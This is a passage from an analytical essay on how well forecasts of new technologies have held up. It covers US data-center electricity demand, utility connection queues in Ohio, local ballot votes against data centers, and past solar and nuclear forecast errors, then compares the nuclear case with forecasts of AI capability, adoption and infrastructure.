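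The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly industrial countries, uses a method much like Berkeley Lab's. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that in the IEA's base case, data centers' electricity use worldwide rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives a commercial forecast.

| Forecast for the United States | Published | Data center use in 2030, TWh | Share of US electricity |
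|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Early 2025 | about 430 | |
| EPRI | February 2026 | 380–790 | 9–17% |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | 649 (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| S&P Global | 2026 edition | 728 | |

Berkeley Lab's central figure requires growth of

$$\left(\frac{649}{192}\right)^{1/6} - 1 \approx 22.5\%$$

a year, which doubles use about every three and a half years. It is half as much again as the IEA's figure from about a year before. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about chip shipments, since the methods are so similar.

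Forecasters disagree about how much electricity US data centers use now. S&P Global puts it at 366 TWh in 2025, nearly double Berkeley Lab's figure for 2024. Use can't have grown that much in a year, so the two must be counting different things or measuring them differently. Nobody keeps a complete national inventory of data centers. Huber and Mills's mistake is a reason to take this disagreement seriously, because an error in the starting level carries through to the final year even if the growth rate is right.

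Forecasters have raised some of their AI forecasts and lowered others. EPRI's range is about 60% higher than its 2024 estimates because companies announced many new projects. Berkeley Lab also raised its outlook, but found that 2024 was at the low end of its earlier range. Market researchers have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of what buyers will spend, because each chip is becoming larger and more expensive. The 1970s forecasters, by contrast, lowered almost all their forecasts year after year.

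Some inputs to Berkeley Lab's model are weak. Berkeley Lab assumes that servers answering users' requests run at 20% of their computing capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, about two-thirds of what all US data centers used in 2024. Berkeley Lab also assumes, for lack of better data, that every custom AI chip in the world goes to the United States. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the estimates for later years depend on analysts' judgment.

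Calculating the percentage shares also requires a forecast of total US electricity use. Smith and colleagues take theirs from NERC, the reliability body whose ten-year projections fell eight times in a row after 1977. Their shares imply that total use will grow 5% a year, from about 4,090 TWh in 2024 to 5,500 TWh in 2030, while EPRI expects growth of 2–3.6% a year. If NERC's forecast is again too high, data centers' share would exceed 11.8% even if they used exactly the forecast 649 TWh. On these figures, data centers account for only a third of the expected growth in demand, so much of the risk of overbuilding is unrelated to AI.

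Forecasters in Texas expect even faster growth, with the state's yearly electricity use more than doubling between 2025 and 2035, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*. That is growth of at least 7% a year, the rate that planners wrongly expected in the 1970s. The Texas planners are counting specific customers instead of extending a national trend, so the accuracy of their forecast depends on how many of those customers are real.

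### From connection request to load forecast

A data center's electricity use usually enters a load forecast long before anyone builds it. The American Electric Power company (AEP) has described how this worked in its territory, which lies partly in PJM, the grid that runs from New Jersey to Illinois:

1. A developer asks the local utility for a connection of, say, 100 megawatts in 2030, and joins a queue.
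2. The utility studies which lines and substations the project would need.
3. It multiplies the requests by a factor, since it doesn't expect all of that load. AEP used 60% in Ohio and Indiana.
4. It assigns the load to particular years. AEP put customers who were waiting for new transmission lines in 2030, and PJM's staff asked it to spread them over three years.
5. PJM adds this to the other utilities' figures and plans the grid for the total.

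A request costs little compared with a data center, so developers can apply to several utilities and keep the fastest or cheapest offer. The Bulletin calls this "queue shopping". Suppose each developer applies to three utilities for the same project, and half of the projects fall through. The queues then hold

$$\frac{3}{0.5} = 6$$

times as much capacity as anyone will build. Counting 60% of each request would still leave the forecast 3.6 times too high. Even the finished data centers use only about half of the connection capacity they ask for, by Berkeley Lab's estimate, because they want spare capacity for failures and maintenance. A utility can correct for that with ordinary data from existing customers. It has more trouble with the duplicates, because it can't see its neighbors' queues.

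By the summer of 2025, AEP's Ohio subsidiary had requests from 50 customers for 30 GW and had stopped accepting new ones. Peak demand from all its existing customers was 8 to 10.5 GW. In July the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered stricter terms for data centers. Customers in the queue had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee, which the law firm Vorys put at $10,000 to $100,000. Those who went ahead then had to sign long contracts.

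The queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. In September 2025, AEP (2025) told PJM that it was now counting only projects whose developers had paid for a study. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that by February 2026 customers had signed for 5.6 GW, or 19% of the original requests. If AEP had counted 60% of the original 30 GW, its forecast would have been more than three times the amount customers signed for.

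A fee of at most $100,000 is tiny compared with the cost of a large data center, so developers who wouldn't pay it can't have been very serious about the site. The later fall from 13 GW to 5.6 GW is harder to interpret. AEP had said that a shortage of transmission capacity was keeping some customers from signing contracts, and the new terms also made grid power more expensive. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the rules push companies to generate their own electricity, since an on-site gas turbine can be running in 12 to 18 months while a grid connection takes four or five years. Some of the missing demand may therefore have moved to on-site generation or to another state. The institute favors free markets and opposes the tariff, but its objection is good. A shrinking queue shows how much load a utility should plan for, which may be less than data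 centers will use.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members also pay for the grid, takes nearly the opposite view. It contends that AEP's figures were inflated from the beginning, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. AEP earns a return on the lines it builds, so it had some reason not to examine a long queue too closely.

AEP Ohio still has nearly 18 GW of signed data center contracts, including agreements from before the new rules, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. If those customers use half of what they reserved, they will need about as much power as all other customers in the utility's territory use at peak.

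### The risk of forecasting too little

US electricity use is growing again after nearly two decades of flat demand. It has risen by more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which the Bulletin says is more than it rose in the previous 15 years. A planner who distrusted every forecast of rising demand because of the 1970s would have missed this growth.

Underestimating demand can also do harm soon after the forecast is made. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had prepared for, and grid operators cut power to nearly half a million people over two days. Utilities can't fix such a shortage quickly, because a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build and a long transmission line takes more than ten. A data center takes only a few years. In the 1970s, by contrast, most customers' demand usually grew slowly and predictably compared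 with the time it took to build a plant.

However, a company can also cancel a data center quickly, leaving the utility with a power station built to supply it.

### Did anyone forecast the opposition?

Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast of opposition to data centers, such as the share of projects that local objections would stop by 2030. EPRI lists permitting among its uncertainties, along with labor and supply chains, but doesn't mention the public. Smith and colleagues leave out changes in regulation because putting numbers on them would require speculation. The Bulletin came closest. It warned that at least nine states had considered repealing tax breaks and that New York was considering a one-year moratorium, but it gave no probabilities. Forecasters of nuclear capacity hadn't put numbers on public opposition either.

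On November 3, 2026, US voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in ten states, and sided against the data centers in 40 of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that all 41 would have restricted construction. The breakdown in Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, is different:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
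|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statements against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approvals for data centers | 6 | Failed |
| Non-binding statements in favor | 7 | Failed |

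Six local votes earlier in the year had gone the same way. The places that voted aren't a representative sample of the country, because measures reach the ballot mostly where people are already angry. At least 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, including four in the town of Wilmington, and nine of the 41 had no legal force.

Voters gave mostly local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. People could object to a large warehouse or a smelter for much the same reasons.

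Separate surveys show that worry about AI itself is also widespread. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

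These figures and the ballot results don't necessarily describe one movement. A person can fear superintelligence and still want the tax revenue from a data center, or use a chatbot every day and vote against a data center nearby. Neither the ballots nor these polls covered both issues, so they can't show how much worry about AI overlaps with opposition to data centers. The distinction matters for forecasting because the remedies differ. A developer can answer a complaint about bills by paying for its own power lines, but that wouldn't address the concern that the technology is moving too fast.

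Local bans will probably affect where companies build data centers more than how much they build, at least for now. EPRI finds that developers are already spreading to new states in search of power, land and faster permits. A statewide moratorium would be a bigger obstacle. Laws and court rulings were often bigger obstacles to nuclear power than votes were.

### Deposits, contracts and several futures

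If nobody can forecast data center demand reliably, utilities can still change who pays when a forecast is wrong. The simplest method is to charge a deposit or a non-refundable fee for each application. This works best for discouraging duplicate applications, because the amounts are far too small to pay for a power station.

A take-or-pay contract goes further by making customers pay for most of the capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. AEP Ohio's large data center customers must pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 would still pay for 85. This gives companies good reason not to reserve more than they need, which also improves the forecast. By September 2025, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and Wyoming had also approved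 separate treatment for data centers, according to EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2025).

These contracts leave part of the risk with everyone else. Suppose a utility builds equipment that it pays off in equal amounts over 30 years. Twelve years of payments at 85% cover

$$\frac{12 \times 0.85}{30} = 34\%$$

of the total, or a little over half if future payments are discounted at 7% a year. If the data center closes in year 13 and nobody replaces it, other customers pay the rest. The contract is also worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay and the courts' willingness to enforce it. Washington's supreme court released most of the 88 utilities behind Plants 4 and 5 from a similar promise.

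The Bulletin's other advice is to stop planning for a single most likely future. A utility would test its plans against, say, nine scenarios. If a new power plant is needed in seven of them, the utility might build it and look for ways to limit the damage in the other two, perhaps by choosing a smaller unit or one it can delay. This is sensible, but the planners choose the scenarios, so seven out of nine doesn't mean a 78% chance that the plant will be needed. All nine scenarios can also be wrong if they rest on the same core assumption.

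That could happen with the current forecast ranges. EPRI's low end is 380 TWh and Berkeley Lab's is 521 TWh, so both organizations project that data centers will use at least twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Smith and colleagues say they don't model a sharp change in the market. A utility that wants to know what a collapse in AI investment would cost its customers will have to model that scenario itself.

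## Whether the nuclear case is a fair guide to AI

Writers on forecasting often cite the nuclear power forecasts because they were so wrong. Marvel and May, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, list them among past predictions that were "spectacularly wrong", along with a 1954 promise by Lewis Strauss, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that household electricity would be "too cheap to meter". But because people remember the nuclear case for the size of its error, it can't show how large forecasting errors usually are, or whether forecasts are usually too high or too low.

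Suppose forecasters predict the growth of 50 technologies without bias, and a one-standard-deviation error is a factor of two in either direction. The worst overestimate of the 50 will typically be almost five times too high, and anyone who hears only about that one will think forecasters are far too optimistic. A fair test needs technologies besides nuclear power, including some that forecasters underestimated.

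### Solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of the opposite error. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares the agency's past projections with what happened. US solar generation in 2021 was 163.7 billion kilowatt-hours.

| Edition | Forecast for 2021, billion kWh | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3.5 | 47 |
| 2010 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
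| 2013 | 37.6 | 4.4 |
| 2015 | 52.4 | 3.1 |
| 2016 | 115.1 | 1.4 |
| 2018 | 159.0 | 1.03 |
| 2020 | 181.1 | 0.90 |

The 2007 edition did worse on both measures used for the nuclear forecasts. It was too low by a factor of 47 after 14 years, while the IAEA's nuclear figure was too high by a factor of ten after 25. Its error in annual growth was about 27 percentage points, compared with nine for the IAEA's figure. But it did much less harm, because the solar power it failed to predict came to only about 4% of US electricity sales and nobody had built anything that turned out not to be needed.

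EIA has a partial excuse. Its main projection assumes that current laws stay in force and that tax credits expire on schedule, but Congress repeatedly extended the credits for solar and wind.

Commercial forecasters had no such rule, and their forecasts were also too low. In 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected the world to add at most 120–125 GW of solar a year through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Annual additions passed that level in 2020, during the pandemic. Figures in pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) imply additions of about 540 GW in 2024, more than four times Wood Mackenzie's maximum, and 605 GW in 2025.

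Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University, writing in pv magazine, reviewed the International Energy Agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power were far too low. Even in its most ambitious 2022 scenario, yearly solar additions peaked at 657 GW in 2040, a level the world had nearly reached by 2025. In the agency's 2025 outlook, as pv magazine reports it, additions average 540 GW a year to 2035 under existing policies. That is less than the world had just added, but it could prove right if China, which accounts for 61% of the total, slows down. Lopez and colleagues favor an entirely renewable energy system, so their own forecast that additions may reach 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s could prove far too high.

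*The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that modelers missed solar's growth because they used old data, ignored learning curves, and set in advance a maximum for how much solar the world could install and a minimum for its cost. The IIASA team had also set limits in advance, on how fast each energy source could grow. Its limits allowed breeder reactors to expand rapidly in its projections, unlike the later caps, which kept projected solar growth low.

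Forecasters underestimated progress in batteries in much the same way. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which together imply that battery packs will cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper's own forecast for 2050 is $27. It extends past trends, in which cost fell by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production and production grew by 60% a year. But at that growth rate, production doubles about every 18 months, and continuing both trends for 26 years would bring the price below one dollar. The $27 forecast must therefore assume that growth slows at some point. Forecasters have to judge when a trend will end, even if it has fit past data almost perfectly.

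### Nuclear forecasts after 1990

Official nuclear forecasts later became too low, at least in the United States. EIA's *Comparisons With Other Forecasts, and Performance of Past IEO Forecasts* (2005) found that its outlooks from 1990 to 1999 consistently underestimated world nuclear energy use in 2000, though by no more than 13%. Most of the error came from the US figures. After Chernobyl and years of trouble over waste, EIA's analysts expected American reactors to start closing. Instead, operators extended the reactors' lives and ran them for more hours a year.

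The IAEA's 1996 forecast of nuclear capacity for the same year was about 5% too high. EIA had forecast energy rather than capacity, and the existing reactors produced more energy than expected.

EIA then raised its forecast of world nuclear capacity in 2020 five times in a row, from 303 GW in its 2000 edition to 351, 359, 382, 401 and finally 411 GW in its 2005 edition, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International (NEI 2005). The IAEA had earlier made a similar run of cuts. World capacity was 377 GW at the end of 2024. If it was about the same in 2020, EIA's 2000 forecast was about a fifth too low and its 2005 forecast somewhat too high.

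Since then nuclear power has been the easiest source of electricity to forecast. EIA's projections of US nuclear generation for 2006–2021 were off by 4% on average, compared with 46% for solar and 49% for coal. Utilities were building almost no reactors, so forecasters mostly had to predict how long existing ones would keep running.

### Did energy forecasters get better?

O'Neill and Desai (2003), in *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption*, studied the projections that EIA had published since 1982. Those up to nine years ahead were off by about 2% on average, and those 10 to 13 years ahead by about 4%. Forecasts from the early 1970s had much larger errors. But EIA had overestimated GDP by more than 15% at horizons of ten years or more, and underestimated energy use per dollar of GDP by about as much. The two errors cancelled, as Landsberg's had in 1980, so correcting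 only the GDP forecast would have made the energy forecast worse.

O'Neill and Desai found no sign that EIA's projections improved over time. When they compared projections with equal horizons, the model that EIA adopted in 1994 did about as well as the old one. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation 2005* (2005) found smaller average errors under the new model than for the series as a whole for 14 of 17 quantities, but it averaged over all horizons, and the newer projections had had less time to go wrong.

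The direction of a forecasting bias can change quickly, as it did in EIA's forecasts of electricity sales. The mid-1990s editions were up to 11% too low, as sales grew by about 2.5% a year. EIA raised its long-run growth rate from 1.2% a year in the 1994 edition to 1.9% in the 2002 edition. Sales grew by only 0.5% a year from 2001 to 2020, so the 2002 edition was 32% too high for 2020. Adjusting the 2002 forecast upward to correct for the underestimates of the 1990s would have made its error larger.

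The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), still finds energy use below the projections and attributes this to new efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and a shift toward less energy-intensive industries. In its 2026 outlook, EIA (2026) renamed its main projection the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to treat it as the most likely case. The new name and warning describe the projection more accurately, but they make it harder to hold EIA to a forecast.

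### Expert judgment against cost trends

Single technologies, however famous, can't show which way of forecasting works best. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' predictions with simple models for six energy technologies. The models used either Wright's law, which is the learning curve that planners had expected reactors to follow, or Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If cumulative production *n* grows exponentially at rate *g*, the two are the same:

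$$C = C_0\,n^{-b}, \quad n = e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = C_0\,e^{-bgt}$$

They give different forecasts only when production speeds up or stalls.

Meng and colleagues built each model forecast from the data available in an earlier year, then compared the model and expert forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models' 5th–95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods' medians were still too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policy and market changes made costs fall faster than past data implied.

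CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions against generalizing, because the longest forecasts covered only ten years and the technologies were related. The same policies helped several of them at once, so the six results amount to fewer than six independent tests.

A much larger sample comes from Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who used cost data on 53 technologies. They treated each cost as following a steady trend with random shocks, made forecasts from past data, and checked whether the errors grew as the theory predicted. If we ignore the correlation between one year's shock and the next, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of cost is roughly

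$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With shocks of 15% and 20 years of data, a one-standard-deviation error is a factor of 1.8 after ten years and 3.1 after 25. The AEC's 1974 range for world nuclear capacity 26 years ahead allowed for a factor of only about 1.3 on either side of its middle. (Capacity isn't cost, but it is hardly easier to predict.)

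Few long-range forecasts of any kind are suitable for scoring. O'Neill and Desai quote Vaclav Smil's verdict that energy forecasters "missed every important shift of the past two generations", but his catalog of failures has the same selection problem as the nuclear case. Half of the Metaculus forecasts used in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) looked no more than 118 days ahead, because most of the site's long-term questions are still open.

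Scoring long-range AI forecasts now also exaggerates how often milestones arrive early. Suppose a researcher in 2023 gave ten milestones a median date of 2040. In 2026, the only milestones anyone can score are those AI has already reached, all of them early. It is too soon to count any that will come late. AI's early success with famous mathematical problems is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress. The one-year forecasts of benchmark scores avoid this problem because they all came due together, and their errors were mostly modest.

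Even the direction of change in AI forecasts is less clear than people say. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift toward earlier dates for human-level AI, but the survey medians it lists first moved later, from about 2050 to 2061, and then earlier, to 2047.

### Reactors and AI compared

If forecasters can miss in either direction, it would help to know which kinds of technology they overestimate. The table compares nuclear power with three things people forecast about AI.

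| Feature | Nuclear power, 1970s | AI capability | AI use | AI infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | 8–11 years | Months to train a model | Minutes to sign up, years to reorganize a firm | A few years for a data center, longer for power lines |
| Unit size | About 1 GW | One model, which developers can copy cheaply | One worker or firm | Very large sites full of identical machines |
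| Licensing | Federal approval for every plant | Little before release in the US | Strict in fields such as medicine, light elsewhere | Local permits and a grid connection |
| Speed of feedback | About a decade | Weeks | Months to years | Years |
| Costs | Rising | Falling for a given ability, rising for the newest models | Mostly falling | Falling per calculation, rising per chip |
| Physical investment | Very large | Large, through computing power | Small for the user | Very large |

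Capability is the part of AI that least resembles nuclear power. A builder who started a reactor in 1970 learned its actual cost in about 1981, after others had repeated the same mistakes. An AI developer can test a model within weeks and change the next one. Opponents could also stop a reactor by challenging its license, but there is usually no comparable proceeding for a new model.

The nuclear forecasts predicted how much capacity utilities would build, not how well reactors would work, though reactor performance did improve. The closest AI counterpart to the 3,600 GW forecast is a forecast of the number of data centers or users, not of test scores.

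Research on other energy technologies gives some support to comparing features this way. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that small, modular products such as solar panels and heat pumps can spread faster than centralized plants because each purchase risks less money, and that their growth is especially hard to project. IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that the world added about 110 GW of batteries in 2025, while builders started work on just over 12 GW of reactors.

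*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses such features to estimate how fast a technology's costs will fall. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex the technology's parts were and how much each site needed its own design, then based their estimates on the answers. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is promising, but the researchers checked the method against outcomes that had already happened, and none of the three technologies was nuclear power.

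AI use falls between the extremes. A worker can start using a chatbot without anyone's permission, but a hospital that wants to let one make diagnoses has to deal with regulators, insurers and its own staff.

The nuclear comparison fits AI best on infrastructure. Utilities have to commit to power stations and lines years before they know how much demand there will be, local voters can block sites, and other customers may have to pay for what goes unused. But a company can open a data center in stages and run the halls it has finished, whereas the Washington Public Power Supply System got no electricity from Plant 1, which it stopped building at 65% complete.

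These three comparisons partly overlap. Developers need data centers to train better models, so a shortage of power could also slow gains in capability, and the nuclear record would then matter indirectly for capability too. The features that mattered are also easier to pick out now that we know how nuclear and solar power turned out. Unit size, licensing and cost trends could each explain why the two turned out differently, and two cases alone can't show which was decisive.

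### Do institutions set the pace, or can AI set its own?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. In work where mistakes are dangerous, firms and regulators have good reason to go slowly, however well a model does on tests.

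Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor and leaving everything else alone. The large gains came when they redesigned buildings and production lines around electricity, which took about 40 years.

The opposing view is that AI could speed up its own development. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines. *AI 2027* quantifies this speedup with a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. In the scenario, the multiplier keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research.

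This argument partly avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because the first customer for an AI researcher is the company that built it. It needs no license, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganize. The harder question is whether discoveries become more difficult faster than AI becomes more able. Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort is proportional to its ability *A*, and that the effort needed for a given percentage improvement rises as *A* to the power *β*. Then

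$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; \frac{A}{A^{\beta}} = A^{1-\beta}$$

If *β* is 0.8, each doubling of ability takes 13% less time than the one before, while at 1.2 each takes 15% more. A modest difference in one uncertain number therefore determines whether progress explodes or gradually slows, much as a 2% cost difference determined whether breeder reactors were built in IIASA's model. The formula also leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments and which AI can't multiply just by thinking faster.

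Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that test scores can rise quickly while productivity barely moves for years. The evidence so far fits this, since most executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on productivity. But *AI 2027* doesn't require large effects on ordinary firms before AI automates research, so the survey is only weak evidence against it.

The self-acceleration view implies that progress should speed up as AI does more of the research. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months instead of every seven, which fits this view. But companies were also spending far more on computing power, which could have caused the speedup. And in 2025 measurable progress was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted.

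A better test would be whether progress keeps accelerating when computing power and research staff grow no faster than before. Outsiders can't easily run that test, because the companies hold most of the data on how they divide research between people and machines.
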